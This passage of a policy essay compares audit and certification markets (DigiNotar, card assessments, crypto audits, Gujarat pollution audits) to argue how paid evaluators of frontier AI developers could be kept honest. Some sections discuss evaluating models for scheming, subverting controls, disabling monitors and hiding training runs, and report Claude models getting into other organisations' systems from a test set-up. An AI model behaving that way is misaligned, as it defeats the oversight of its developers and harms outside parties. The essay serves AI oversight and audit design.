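The AICPA is also revising the underlying standards to strengthen requirements on evidence and risk assessment. The revisions weren't final by late August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026). Any remaining weakness could also affect checks on AI agents, because the AICPA has paired the SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification.

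Peer review leaves a record that outsiders can use. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, collected 24,041 peer review records and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 examinations. He works for a vendor in the same market and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone choosing an accountant can look up the same records. Customers of frontier model developers have no similar records about the models' evaluators.

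### The DigiNotar breach

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that the site really belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities vouch for a site's identity by issuing it a digital certificate. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust and require them to pass regular audits, which the authorities pay for. A browser will generally accept a certificate for any site from any trusted authority, so one careless authority can endanger visitors to any site.

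DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that served many of the Dutch government's websites. On 1 November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's system for issuing certificates met two European standards. The certification was to last three years, with a further audit each year.

Hackers had broken into DigiNotar by June 2011. They issued 531 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's sites that could let an attacker read people's email, and may have compromised up to 300,000 users in Iran. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reports that the company lacked basic security controls. Investigators from the Dutch firm Fox-IT found no antivirus software on the servers they examined.

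DigiNotar cancelled about 200 of the false certificates in July but missed the one for Google. An outside auditor missed it too, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents. The Dutch trade press concluded that this auditor was PwC, but the Center found little solid proof of that. An Iranian Gmail user reported the certificate in late August, after Google's Chrome browser warned him about it.

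The browser makers Google, Microsoft and Mozilla then stopped trusting any certificate DigiNotar had issued. This effectively ended its certificate business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. The companies could act within days because they controlled the list of certificate authorities their browsers trusted and didn't have to prove negligence in court.

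### Should Mozilla have dropped PwC?

Punishing the auditor, PwC, was harder. Schultze (2011) asked on Mozilla's public mailing list, in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, whether Mozilla would keep accepting PwC's audits. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla replied that this was still undecided.

Jean-Marc Desperrier, another contributor, gave three possible explanations for the failure: DigiNotar might have honestly met standards that were too weak, it might have hidden problems from PwC, or PwC might have done a poor job. Only the last would justify dropping PwC, and Mozilla couldn't tell which was true. PwC's one-page certificate lists the standards and services it covers but describes none of the tests. Schultze thought Mozilla should have required authorities to publish more of the audit.

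Ian G, a contributor who had worked as an auditor, doubted that more documents would help. He expected PwC to offer a plausible story that outsiders couldn't disprove, and thought that any rival firm hired to check it would want to protect the industry. He also pointed out that auditors accept some chance of error, while a browser either trusts an authority or doesn't, so Mozilla was treating a judgement about probabilities as a guarantee.

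His own example partly undercuts his pessimism about documents. About two years earlier, another authority, Comodo, had suffered a failure, and people who went back to its audit report found the weakness described there "in black & white". The auditor had done its job, but nobody had read the report carefully enough to act on it. The same could happen with METR's reports on Anthropic if customers and officials read only the headline finding.

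Lucas Adamski proposed a simpler rule. If an authority passed an audit and hackers then broke in, Mozilla would reject its auditor's work for six months. A second case would bring a year's suspension, and a third a permanent ban. The rule would certainly get auditors' attention, and Mozilla wouldn't need to work out who was at fault. But it would also punish a careful auditor whose client was unlucky or dishonest, and good auditors might refuse to work for the riskiest authorities, which need them most. Such a rule would suit frontier models poorly if only a few firms evaluated them, since one bad year might remove most of those firms.

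### How Mozilla rejected an auditor

Five years later Mozilla had better evidence when it investigated WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, and StartCom, which used WoSign's systems. Browser makers had begun to block new certificates that relied on SHA-1, an ageing method of protecting them from forgery. Mozilla concluded that WoSign and StartCom had backdated some certificates to get around the block.

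Mozilla could work this out partly because Google's Certificate Transparency project publishes logs of the certificates that authorities issue. One certificate for an Australian payments company appeared in the logs in June 2016 but carried an earlier date. An auditor could have compared the dates too. The Register (2016) reported Mozilla's complaint that WoSign's auditor, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, had "failed to detect multiple issues they should have detected".

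About a month after publishing its findings, Mozilla announced that it would stop trusting new certificates from both companies and no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office. EY's other member firms could still audit certificate authorities. A dominant firm is hard to punish because banning all of it could leave the market short of auditors, so banning one office was a proportionate response. It removed the auditors Mozilla distrusted and showed EY's other offices that they could be banned too.

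Websites still depended on the two companies, so Google (2016) kept accepting some older certificates to give sites time to move to other authorities, then removed these exceptions in stages. A government that wanted to bar a dominant AI evaluator could phase it out in a similar way. That would take longer, because a new evaluator would need months to learn how a developer works, whereas a website can buy a new certificate in minutes.

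Mozilla increased two terms in the earlier formula for an evaluator's incentives without winning any damages. The public logs raised the chance that a cover-up would be discovered, and the ban raised the amount of business the auditor would lose.

### Payment card assessments

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require companies that handle card payments to meet a security standard. Large companies hire and pay an approved assessor to check them every year. Banks rely on the result because they may have to cover the cost of fraud and replace stolen cards.

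Assessors passed several companies shortly before or during a major theft. Heartland Payment Systems, an American processor, passed its assessment in 2008 and disclosed in January 2009 that thieves had stolen data on a vast number of cards. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, about two months before thieves began taking the details of some 40 million cards.

After the Heartland breach, Visa argued that no company had ever been found to meet the standard at the time it was breached. That may be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because an assessor who visits in April can't see a setting that someone changes in August. Once investigators know how the thieves got in, they can also usually find some requirement the company had broken. If a breach always cancels the certificate in hindsight, a bank can't use the certificate to judge how likely a breach is.

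Banks and insurers have sued the assessors. In 2008 Merrick Bank sued Savvis, which had certified the processor CardSystems before a large theft that came to light in 2005. Two banks sued Target and the security firm Trustwave in 2014 but soon withdrew their claims. Heartland's insurers sued Trustwave in 2018, nearly ten years after the breach. Such delays would weaken the threat of a lawsuit even if every claim succeeded, because the people who did the assessment may have changed jobs long before anyone has to pay.

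A list of famous failures makes certification look worse than it is, because the breaches that good assessors prevent never make the news. These failures therefore don't prove that security checks are useless. A fair study would compare breach rates at similar companies with and without a certificate, and would account for companies often seeking certification because they hold data that thieves want.

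### Who could do the browser makers' job for AI?

Browser makers had a strong reason to be strict, since a bad certificate would harm their users, who might blame the browser. They could also replace almost any certificate authority. Business customers of frontier models have some of the same motives, and a bank that disliked an evaluation of Claude could switch to one of OpenAI's models. But a single bank is a small part of Anthropic's business, whereas a certificate authority that Chrome and Firefox reject loses almost all of its business.

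The large cloud companies are closer to Mozilla's position, because many businesses reach frontier models through them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could refuse to offer a model without a credible evaluation. But unlike Mozilla, which had no stake in WoSign, they would lose money by being strict, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

The US government has the power to act but hasn't committed to using it. Under the White House Accord, it can criticise a developer that hires a weak evaluator, but there is no list of approved evaluators from which it could remove one. The board committees that will receive the reports can demand changes inside a company, but they are part of that company, so they can't replace an outside reader who is willing to stop dealing with it.

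Frontier evaluation also lacks the kind of public evidence that exposed WoSign. No public log records when a developer trained a model, which tests the developer ran or which results it left out.

Comparing reports, which exposed the Delve drafts, would also be harder with frontier models. Only a handful of reports exist, and evaluators write most of them for a particular model and question. Identical conclusions about two developers would be suspicious, but different conclusions could result from differences in access, tests or models.

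Embedded evaluators have one clear advantage over the card assessors and PwC. Someone who works inside a developer for months can notice when a safeguard stops working, rather than just certify that it exists at the time of an audit. This depends on the developer letting them stay and keep looking. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks, so it would miss a safeguard that failed in the seventh just as easily as an annual audit would.

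## What does crypto auditing show about new assurance markets?

Crypto companies used the word "audit" for checks that covered only a small part of what could go wrong, and customers often took those checks as proof that a company was safe. The big accounting firms avoided the most questionable clients until investors and a new American law created demand for more thorough checks. Evaluations of frontier models are just as narrow and as easy to mistake for proof of safety. But outsiders learned where crypto audits fell short because they could see the code and the thefts. They can see much less of what happens inside an AI developer.

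### Two products with one name

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. A lending service might use one to take deposits, make loans and sell a borrower's collateral if its price falls. In a smart-contract audit, security specialists read a particular version of the contract's code and look for flaws that would let someone take the money.

In a proof of reserves, a company hires an accountant or another outsider to confirm that it held certain assets on a certain date. Crypto exchanges keep coins for their customers, and stablecoin issuers issue tokens for dollars and promise to redeem them later. Customers of both want to know that the assets exist.

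Suppose an exchange called Harbour hires an accountant to confirm how much bitcoin it has.

| Item | Amount | Did the accountant check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin held | $100 | Yes |
| Owed to customers | $110 | No |
| Owed to lenders | $40 | No |
| Shortfall | $50 | No |

The accountant correctly reports that Harbour has $100. But Harbour owes $150, so if everyone asked for their money at once, it could pay only 67 cents in the dollar. The $40 from lenders might be bitcoin that Harbour borrowed the day before the check and will return the day after. Once it returned the bitcoin, Harbour would have $60 to cover the $110 it owes customers, or about 55 cents in the dollar.

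Staff at the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, warned investors about both problems in *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023). They added that these reports give no assurance about a company's internal controls or what happens to the assets afterwards. In the lightest version, called agreed-upon procedures, the company's managers choose what the accountant checks, and the accountant reports the results without giving an opinion.

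### FTX had an auditor

The exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, had gone further than a proof of reserves. The accounting firm Prager Metis issued two audit reports on FTX between February 2021 and April 2022. According to the SEC (2024), Prager Metis falsely stated that its work met professional standards. The SEC said the firm hadn't properly considered whether it had the skills and resources for the job, and hadn't understood the risk from FTX's ties to Alameda Research, a hedge fund that FTX's chief executive controlled.

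FTX's investors had lost billions, and Prager Metis paid $745,000 to settle without admitting the allegations. It also agreed to hire a consultant to review its methods and accepted limits on taking new audit clients. In a statement quoted in Accounting Today's *Prager Metis to pay $1.95M for FTX audits, independence violations*, the firm called itself a victim of fraud by FTX's managers. That may well be true, since managers who deceive investors usually deceive the auditor too, but it doesn't address the complaint that the firm had taken on work it wasn't equipped to do.

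A full audit therefore gave no protection when the auditor didn't understand the business. The SEC could at least enforce auditing standards, which require a firm to consider its own competence before accepting a client.

The rest of the $1.95 million settled an older case about independence. Prager Metis had included indemnities from its clients in the contracts for more than 200 audits and other engagements. Under American securities rules, an auditor with such an indemnity is not independent. The White House Accord doesn't define competence or independence, so an AI evaluator could accept the same indemnity from a developer.

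### Why Mazars stopped working for Binance

After FTX failed, other exchanges hurried to reassure their customers. Binance hired the South African branch of the accounting firm Mazars, which reported that Binance's bitcoin was worth more than its bitcoin debts (Fortune (2023)). This report was better than Harbour's because it counted some liabilities, but it covered only one of the many currencies Binance dealt in.

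On 16 December 2022 Mazars suspended its work for all its crypto clients, including KuCoin and Crypto.com, because it was worried about how the public understood its proof-of-reserves reports, according to CoinDesk's *Auditing Firm Mazars Pauses Proof-of-Reserves Work for Crypto Clients* (2022). Mazars was probably protecting itself as well as the public, since an exchange that failed after a reassuring report would have implicated its accountant in the scandal. Binance looked for a replacement and said the Big Four had all turned it down (Michigan Public, 2022). Two months later Binance announced that a full audit would take longer than planned, and blamed the limitations of the accounting industry.

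The large firms did take some crypto clients. Fortune noted that Deloitte audited Coinbase, a publicly traded American exchange, and that the blockchain project Tezos used PwC. These firms could choose the clients that looked safest. The companies that customers had most reason to doubt were left with smaller firms, narrower reports or nothing. An AI developer with a poor safety record could end up in the same position if the best evaluators didn't want to be associated with it.

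### Tether gets its audit

Tether issues USDT, the largest stablecoin. American regulators fined it $41 million in 2021 over false claims about its reserves, and under a settlement with New York it had to publish quarterly attestations. According to Blockworks' *Tether Pushes Back Timeline on Audit*, these covered only Tether's own balance sheet on the day of the report. For years Tether said it couldn't get a full audit because the major firms feared for their reputations and crypto had no standard regulations.

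Investors seem to have forced Tether to seek an audit. The company wanted to raise up to $20 billion at a $500 billion valuation, and some investors refused to take part without one. In March 2026 it announced that it had hired a Big Four firm, and put the fundraising on hold. Bloomberg Law's *Tether’s Landmark Fundraise on Hold as Crypto Giant Seeks Audit* (2026) reports that other backers would have invested anyway.

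KPMG finished the work in August. It confirmed that it had given an unqualified opinion on the 2025 accounts of Tether International, the company in El Salvador that issues USDT, meaning that it found the accounts fair in all material respects (Investing.com's *Tether completes first full independent audit from KPMG* (2026)). This is far stronger evidence than the old attestations, because KPMG had to examine debts as well as assets, and a year of profits and cash flows in addition to the closing balance. *Tether has the gold* (Roberts, 2026) reports that KPMG's staff spent weeks handling gold bars in a Swiss vault.

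KPMG's unqualified opinion on Tether supports a narrower claim than Roberts makes in calling it a "seal of approval" that should end doubts about whether reserves fully back USDT. The opinion concerns the accounts for the year that ended in December 2025. Tether hasn't published them, so token holders know KPMG's verdict but can't read the accounts it covers. An unqualified opinion also doesn't mean that a company is safe. Roberts reports that Tether's reserves exceeded its liabilities by $6.8 billion, with $183 billion of USDT in circulation. If the reserves lost about 4 per cent of their value, that surplus would disappear, even if the accounts had been accurate.

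Tether's dealings with the Big Four also show how quickly a company can run short of potential auditors. According to crypto.news, the Financial Times reported that Tether hired PwC to prepare its controls and reporting systems for KPMG's audit. Deloitte checks the reserves behind USAT, Tether's stablecoin for the American market. If Tether needed to replace KPMG, only Deloitte and EY would be left among the Big Four, because PwC would be auditing systems it had helped to set up.

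### What American law now requires

Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins, in July 2025. Issuers must publish monthly reports on their reserves and the number of tokens outstanding. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each report, and an accounting firm registered with the PCAOB must examine it. Issuers with more than $50 billion of stablecoins outstanding must also produce audited annual accounts (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Act takes effect no later than January 2027.

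The monthly report fixes Harbour's most obvious problem by showing what the issuer owes token holders alongside what it has. An issuer could still borrow assets for the day of the count, but the executives who certified the report would be taking a personal risk that managers who ordered a voluntary proof of reserves mostly didn't take.

It isn't yet clear how thorough the accountants have to be. In American accounting, an examination normally means reasonable assurance, but the Center for Audit Quality thinks the monthly reports need further clarification. The OCC (2026), a bank regulator, has proposed rules that cover audits and reports. PCAOB registration may also offer less protection than it seems to. In 2023 the PCAOB's staff pointed out that its inspectors don't review proof-of-reserves work, even when a registered firm does it.

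KPMG's opinion on Tether wouldn't meet the Act's standard for annual audits. According to The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements*, KPMG followed the rules of the accountants' professional body, while the Act requires audits of licensed American issuers to follow PCAOB standards. Few token holders are likely to notice that difference when they read that a Big Four firm has audited Tether.

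Deloitte's work on USAT suggests that clear rules help bring in large firms. Tether launched the token to comply with the new law, and Deloitte signed off on its first reserve report in March 2026, five months before KPMG finished its audit. Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Issuer Tether Uses Deloitte for USAT Reserve Report* (2026) reports reserves of $17.6 million for 17.5 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth the size of USDT. Deloitte could learn the work on a product so small that its failure would have done the firm little harm.

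### How often do thieves rob audited projects?

Smart-contract audits have left a much better record for researchers to study. In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, Beyer (2026) examined 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026, totalling about $7.76 billion. In 105 of them, or 48 per cent, the victim had already had at least one public audit. Those victims lost about $4.3 billion.

That sounds damning, but the share of victims with an audit can't show whether audits work unless we know how many projects had one. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*, counted both groups on two large blockchains up to April 2022:

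| | Projects | Attacked at least once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 563 | 23 | 4.09% |
| Not audited | 213 | 33 | 15.49% |

Here 41 per cent of the victims had an audit, close to Beyer's figure. But nearly three-quarters of all the projects had an audit, which means attackers hit audited projects only about a quarter as often as unaudited ones.

Audits probably didn't cause all of that difference, since a team that pays for an audit may also hire better programmers and guard its passwords more carefully. The researchers also took their list of audits from June 2022, after the attacks, so a project that bought its first audit because of a theft could be counted as an audited victim. That would make audits look less effective than they were. The researchers call the result a rough approximation. In a separate analysis of victims only, they found no strong evidence that precautions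 such as audits reduced the harm. The two results are compatible because an audit could make a theft less likely without making it smaller.

These figures don't help a buyer choose an auditor. Beyer's study draws on 23,818 findings from 22 security firms but doesn't name the firms, so it can't show whether a large specialist such as CertiK misses fewer flaws than a small one. Ranking auditors by how many of their clients were hacked would have the same weakness as his 48 per cent figure, because the firm with the most clients would tend to have the most victims.

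### Thefts the auditors weren't asked to prevent

Many of the largest thefts didn't depend on a flaw in the code. In February 2025 thieves took $1.44 billion from the exchange Bybit by tricking the people who approved its transfers into accepting a disguised change to a wallet contract. Beyer writes that auditors had reviewed the contract but not the interface on which people approved the change. Stolen keys, deception and similar attacks account for about half of the losses in his data. Logic errors, poor code quality and unchecked inputs, three of the most common types of audit finding, make up 37.6 per cent of findings but 3.8 per cent of losses.

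Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026), in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, read the scope of every public audit they could find for the victims of 135 incidents in the first half of 2026. They found earlier audits for 68 victims. In 46 of those cases, the attackers got in through something no audit covered, such as a signing key or a website script. In 20 cases, they used something an auditor had been asked to examine, and two cases were unclear.

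Auditors have an interest in this explanation, because a theft outside an audit's scope reflects less badly on them than a flaw they missed. Beyer works for an audit firm, as do two of the other study's three authors. He puts nine of the twelve largest thefts from audited projects outside the normal scope of an audit, but his own list supports only eight, because the theft from Rari exploited a well-known type of coding flaw. Still, the main finding is hard to dispute for cases like Bybit, and 20 failures out of 68 is an unflattering figure for auditors to publish.

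An audit's age matters as well as its scope. In the 20 cases where an audit covered the point of attack, the closest audit was typically 18 months old, and the oldest was more than four years old. Programmers have drafted but not finalized a standard for recording on the blockchain which version of a contract an auditor reviewed and when.

### Paying for flaws instead of reports

Some crypto projects instead pay people for the flaws they find. In an audit contest, a project publishes its code for a few weeks and divides a prize among the people who find problems. Suppose a lending service offers $200,000 and 150 people take part. One wins $60,000 for finding a flaw that would let a thief empty the service, and two others split $4,000 for reporting the same small error. The participants gain nothing by keeping quiet, whereas an auditor who wants to be hired again may prefer not to upset the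 client. A bug bounty also pays anyone who reports a flaw, but it stays open after the code is in use.

Participants in a contest don't promise to check all the code, so a section with no reported flaws may be sound or may never have been examined. A bounty of $1 million might also fail to tempt someone who could steal $197 million, as a thief did from Euler Finance in 2023. Not every flaw is dangerous, either. Beyer cites research by Perez and Livshits in which automated tools flagged 23,327 contracts as vulnerable, but attackers had exploited fewer than 2 per cent of them. Someone has to decide which flaws deserve a reward, and if the project itself decides, it has a reason to call them minor.

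Contests can miss vulnerabilities too. Code4rena, which runs them, reviewed the exact code of a project called Ekubo less than six months before attackers exploited it. Nobody seems to have compared contests with ordinary audits on similar projects, and this one case doesn't show that contests are worse.

Rewards work best when the person paying can check the claim. A programmer can prove that a smart contract is unsafe by draining the funds from a copy of it, and someone who gets around a model's refusals can hand over the prompt. Proving that a model had hidden goals would be much harder. Contests also give hundreds of strangers access, which developers could allow for a released model but not for their training records. Contests could therefore replace some red-teaming, but not the work of embedded evaluators.

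### Does the comparison with AI hold?

AI systems have already failed in ways that fall outside what an auditor checks. The Claude models got into other organisations' systems from a test set-up that an evaluation of the model alone wouldn't cover, just as Bybit's auditors hadn't covered its approval interface. Reports on models will probably go out of date faster than reports on contracts, since developers retrain models and give them new tools every few months.

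KPMG's work for Tether is a weaker guide to what large firms might do for frontier models. It shows that a Big Four firm can enter a distrusted industry and properly audit a company's accounts, but KPMG has always audited accounts. FTX is the better warning, because its auditor, Prager Metis, knew how to audit but didn't understand its client.

Crypto and frontier AI also differ in who has a reason to demand an audit. Tether's investors wanted to protect their own money, and they could withhold billions until they got an audit. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital, the patients may never have heard of the developer, let alone had a chance to refuse it funding.

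The greatest advantage of studying audits in crypto is that failures are so visible. Anyone can read most of the contracts, thefts appear on a public ledger, and victims complain at once. This let three researchers match 68 thefts to old audit reports within weeks of the last theft. An AI developer can keep its evidence confidential, and if a model quietly did poor safety research, there might be no victim who noticed. Even if all the evidence were public, nobody could repeat the comparison that found thefts were four times as common among unaudited crypto projects. That comparison needed 213 unaudited projects, whereas all six companies that signed the Accord will have an evaluator if they keep their promises.

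## Which rules would keep paid evaluation honest?

The best evidence supports having someone other than the company being evaluated choose and pay the evaluator, and having a second team repeat some of the tests. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India combined these changes and cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Nobody has tried the full combination on AI developers. Most current proposals focus on evaluators' qualifications, access and disclosure, which would help readers judge a report but would do less to change an evaluator's incentive to be lenient.

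### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times to measure pollutants in its air and water. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly chose about half, and made four changes for those factories:

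- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and her co-authors call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

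The other factories' audits were nearly useless to the regulator. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 per cent of these factories met the legal limit, with most readings just below it. Back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of readings. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the tests should have cost, so some auditors probably made up their readings.

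The four changes cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

Factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the drop came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was only slightly over. Accurate reports seem to have changed factories' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

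### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the changes separately. They found some evidence that accuracy pay helped, since reported pollution jumped when that pay began. But it began at the same time for all auditors in the new system, so something else could have caused the jump.

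The changes probably depended on one another. If only the fee had risen, auditors could have kept the extra money without doing more tests. Random assignment wouldn't have helped much if the fee was too low to pay for the readings. And if factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable even with some back-checks.

Gujarat already had several of the rules that people now propose for AI evaluators. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. These rules may have prevented even worse auditing, but they weren't enough to keep audits honest while factories chose and paid the auditors and hardly anyone checked the results.

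### Could someone else choose and pay AI evaluators?

Pooled funding for AI evaluators would be affordable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) very roughly estimates that the most thorough audits of a frontier developer would cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million each, auditing all six signatories of the White House Accord would cost $30 million a year, and repeating a fifth of the work would add $6 million. Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in evaluation capacity.

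The money could come from a levy on developers, from insurers, or from businesses that use the models in high-risk work. Brundage and colleagues list all three options but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

Pooling the money wouldn't help much if developers could still choose which evaluator received it. An outside body would have to assign the evaluators. A completely random draw could send biologists to investigate a model's hidden aims, but the body could draw at random from the evaluators qualified for each question.

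Pooled payment would also leave a consultancy's other income at risk. In the earlier invented example, a firm that reported a flaw had a 30 per cent chance of losing $10 million in evaluation fees and $90 million in advisory income, an average loss of $30 million. If an outside body assigned the firm and paid its fees, the average loss would fall only to $27 million. If the firm gave up the advisory work instead, it would fall to $3 million. A ban on advisory work would therefore do far more than pooled funding to keep a firm like Accenture honest, though pooled funding and assignment would do more for a specialist that depends on evaluation fees.

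Repeating some evaluations would make a cover-up riskier for either kind of firm. Suppose a second team repeated a fifth of all evaluations and always found any flaw the first team had hidden. The chance of discovery would rise from 10 to 28 per cent. The consultancy would then be better off being honest if discovery would cost it more than about $107 million, down from $300 million. Without the advisory work, this threshold would be about $11 million.

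Real repeat tests would miss some flaws. Two people measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, as should two laboratories putting the same virology questions to the same model. But two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model's reasoning shows an intention to deceive. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might try to guess the other's answer. Back-checks would suit test scores and factual claims, but paying evaluators for accuracy would be a bad idea for judgements like these.

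### AVERI's assurance levels

Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes auditing of frontier AI developers. It proposes audits that cover a developer's whole organisation, including its security, its use of unreleased models and how its managers make decisions. Each audit would state one of four AI Assurance Levels, so readers would know how much work supported its conclusion.

| Level | Usual length | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
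|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Careless safety work and selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
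| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a level 1 auditor tests Wren for three weeks and finds no sign that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor has mostly taken Brackley's word about how it trained and uses the model. At level 2, the auditor would also rerun some of Brackley's own tests and check that the model it tested was the one customers received. Both reports might state the same finding, but a reader who saw the levels would know to trust the level 2 report more.

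Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

The proposal's weakness is that it doesn't require funding from outside the developer until level 3. The lower levels have lighter safeguards, such as disclosure of conflicts of interest and, at level 2, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Level 3 has to wait for better technical tools, but a payment pool doesn't need them and could start with level 1 audits.

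The paper's many co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which could get more work if developers adopted the recommendations. That is a reason to examine them carefully, though the levels would also make it harder for these organisations to pass off a quick test as a thorough one.

### Turning access into evidence

An evaluator can work in a developer's offices and still learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that leading developers have promised outsiders access to their operations.

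Apollo Research proposes testing specific claims. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four, on the same subjects as its OpenAI pilot. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make these claims with confidence before it can safely continue. One is that the model never tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use, and another is that monitoring would detect any reasoning about doing so.

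Claims like these are useful because evidence can disprove them. A single record of a model disabling its monitor would disprove the claim about internal use. To test the claim about detection, an evaluator could plant 50 examples of subversive reasoning in the records. If the monitor flagged only 31, the developer would have to withdraw or weaken its claim. An evaluator told only to "assess safety" could more easily call the same result a promising start.

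The method depends on developers making precise claims, but Brundage and colleagues found that developers' statements about how well their safeguards work were often vague. Apollo's four claims cover only scheming, so a developer could satisfy all of them and still have weak protection against biological misuse or theft.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. It suggests starting with how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Unlike a single report at the end of a pilot, quarterly reports would let readers see whether the developer had fixed the problems described in the previous report.

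Evaluators also need to describe their work in comparable ways. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out reporting principles for evaluators of every kind, including developers and government agencies. The principles are meant to help readers interpret and compare results. Publishing this information takes little effort, but it does little to help when a developer refuses to release evidence.

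### Qualifications, licences and inspectors

Desai, the head of Schellman, wants assessors to have minimum qualifications, explain their methods, disclose conflicts of interest and accept independent reviews of their quality. She would have them disclose commercial relationships before the work begins. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it already has credentials that a new competitor would need time to get. Her proposals would still improve on the Accord, which includes none of them. But a developer could still choose and pay a lenient assessor who met all four requirements.

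Existing accreditation mostly covers management practices. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO 42001. It can help a buyer avoid an incompetent certifier, but it doesn't test whether a certifier can detect deception in a frontier model.

Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation designed for that work. Evaluators would first show basic competence in AI, auditing and ethics, and could then qualify in specialities such as alignment or biosecurity. People without accreditation, such as a talented graduate student not yet ready to lead an audit, could still do technical analysis under supervision.

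Under some proposals, governments would set an acceptable level of risk and license private bodies to work out how to check that developers stayed below it. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and that certified developers get some protection in injury lawsuits.

Legal protection would give more developers a reason to seek certification, but it would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to them. Brackley might pay $1 million for a certificate that could save it $50 million in court. If it could choose among five licensed certifiers, it would have a strong reason to pick the most lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in exchange for "shallow audits by unqualified auditors" would leave almost everyone worse off. A state offering such protection should therefore choose the certifier itself and have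 someone else repeat some of the certifier's tests.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in developers, and would let the government block risky training. The power to block training addresses the problem of reports that nobody acts on, which limited the benefits in Gujarat to the worst polluters. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so it might find the law easier to meet than some rivals would, but the law would restrict Anthropic too. The law would still need good rules on who chose and paid the evaluators, because officials could hardly block dangerous training if the evaluators' report called it safe.

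Someone also has to check the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set government-approved standards, inspect evaluators' work and withdraw accreditation from evaluators that do poor work. It could test an evaluation by giving a second evaluator the same access and seeing whether it reached a similar conclusion. Until such a body exists, they want donors, insurers, investors and AI companies to pay for independent studies of audit quality.

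### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Who proposes or has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or government funding | Evaluators fear losing fees | A levy or public money, and a body to manage it | Anthropic in principle; Duflo and colleagues tried a pool |
| Assignment by an outside body | Developers can shop for a lenient evaluator | Developers lose control over who sees their secrets | Duflo and colleagues tried it |
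| Ban on advisory work | Evaluators profit from the developer's products | Excludes many consultancies | AI Evaluator Forum |
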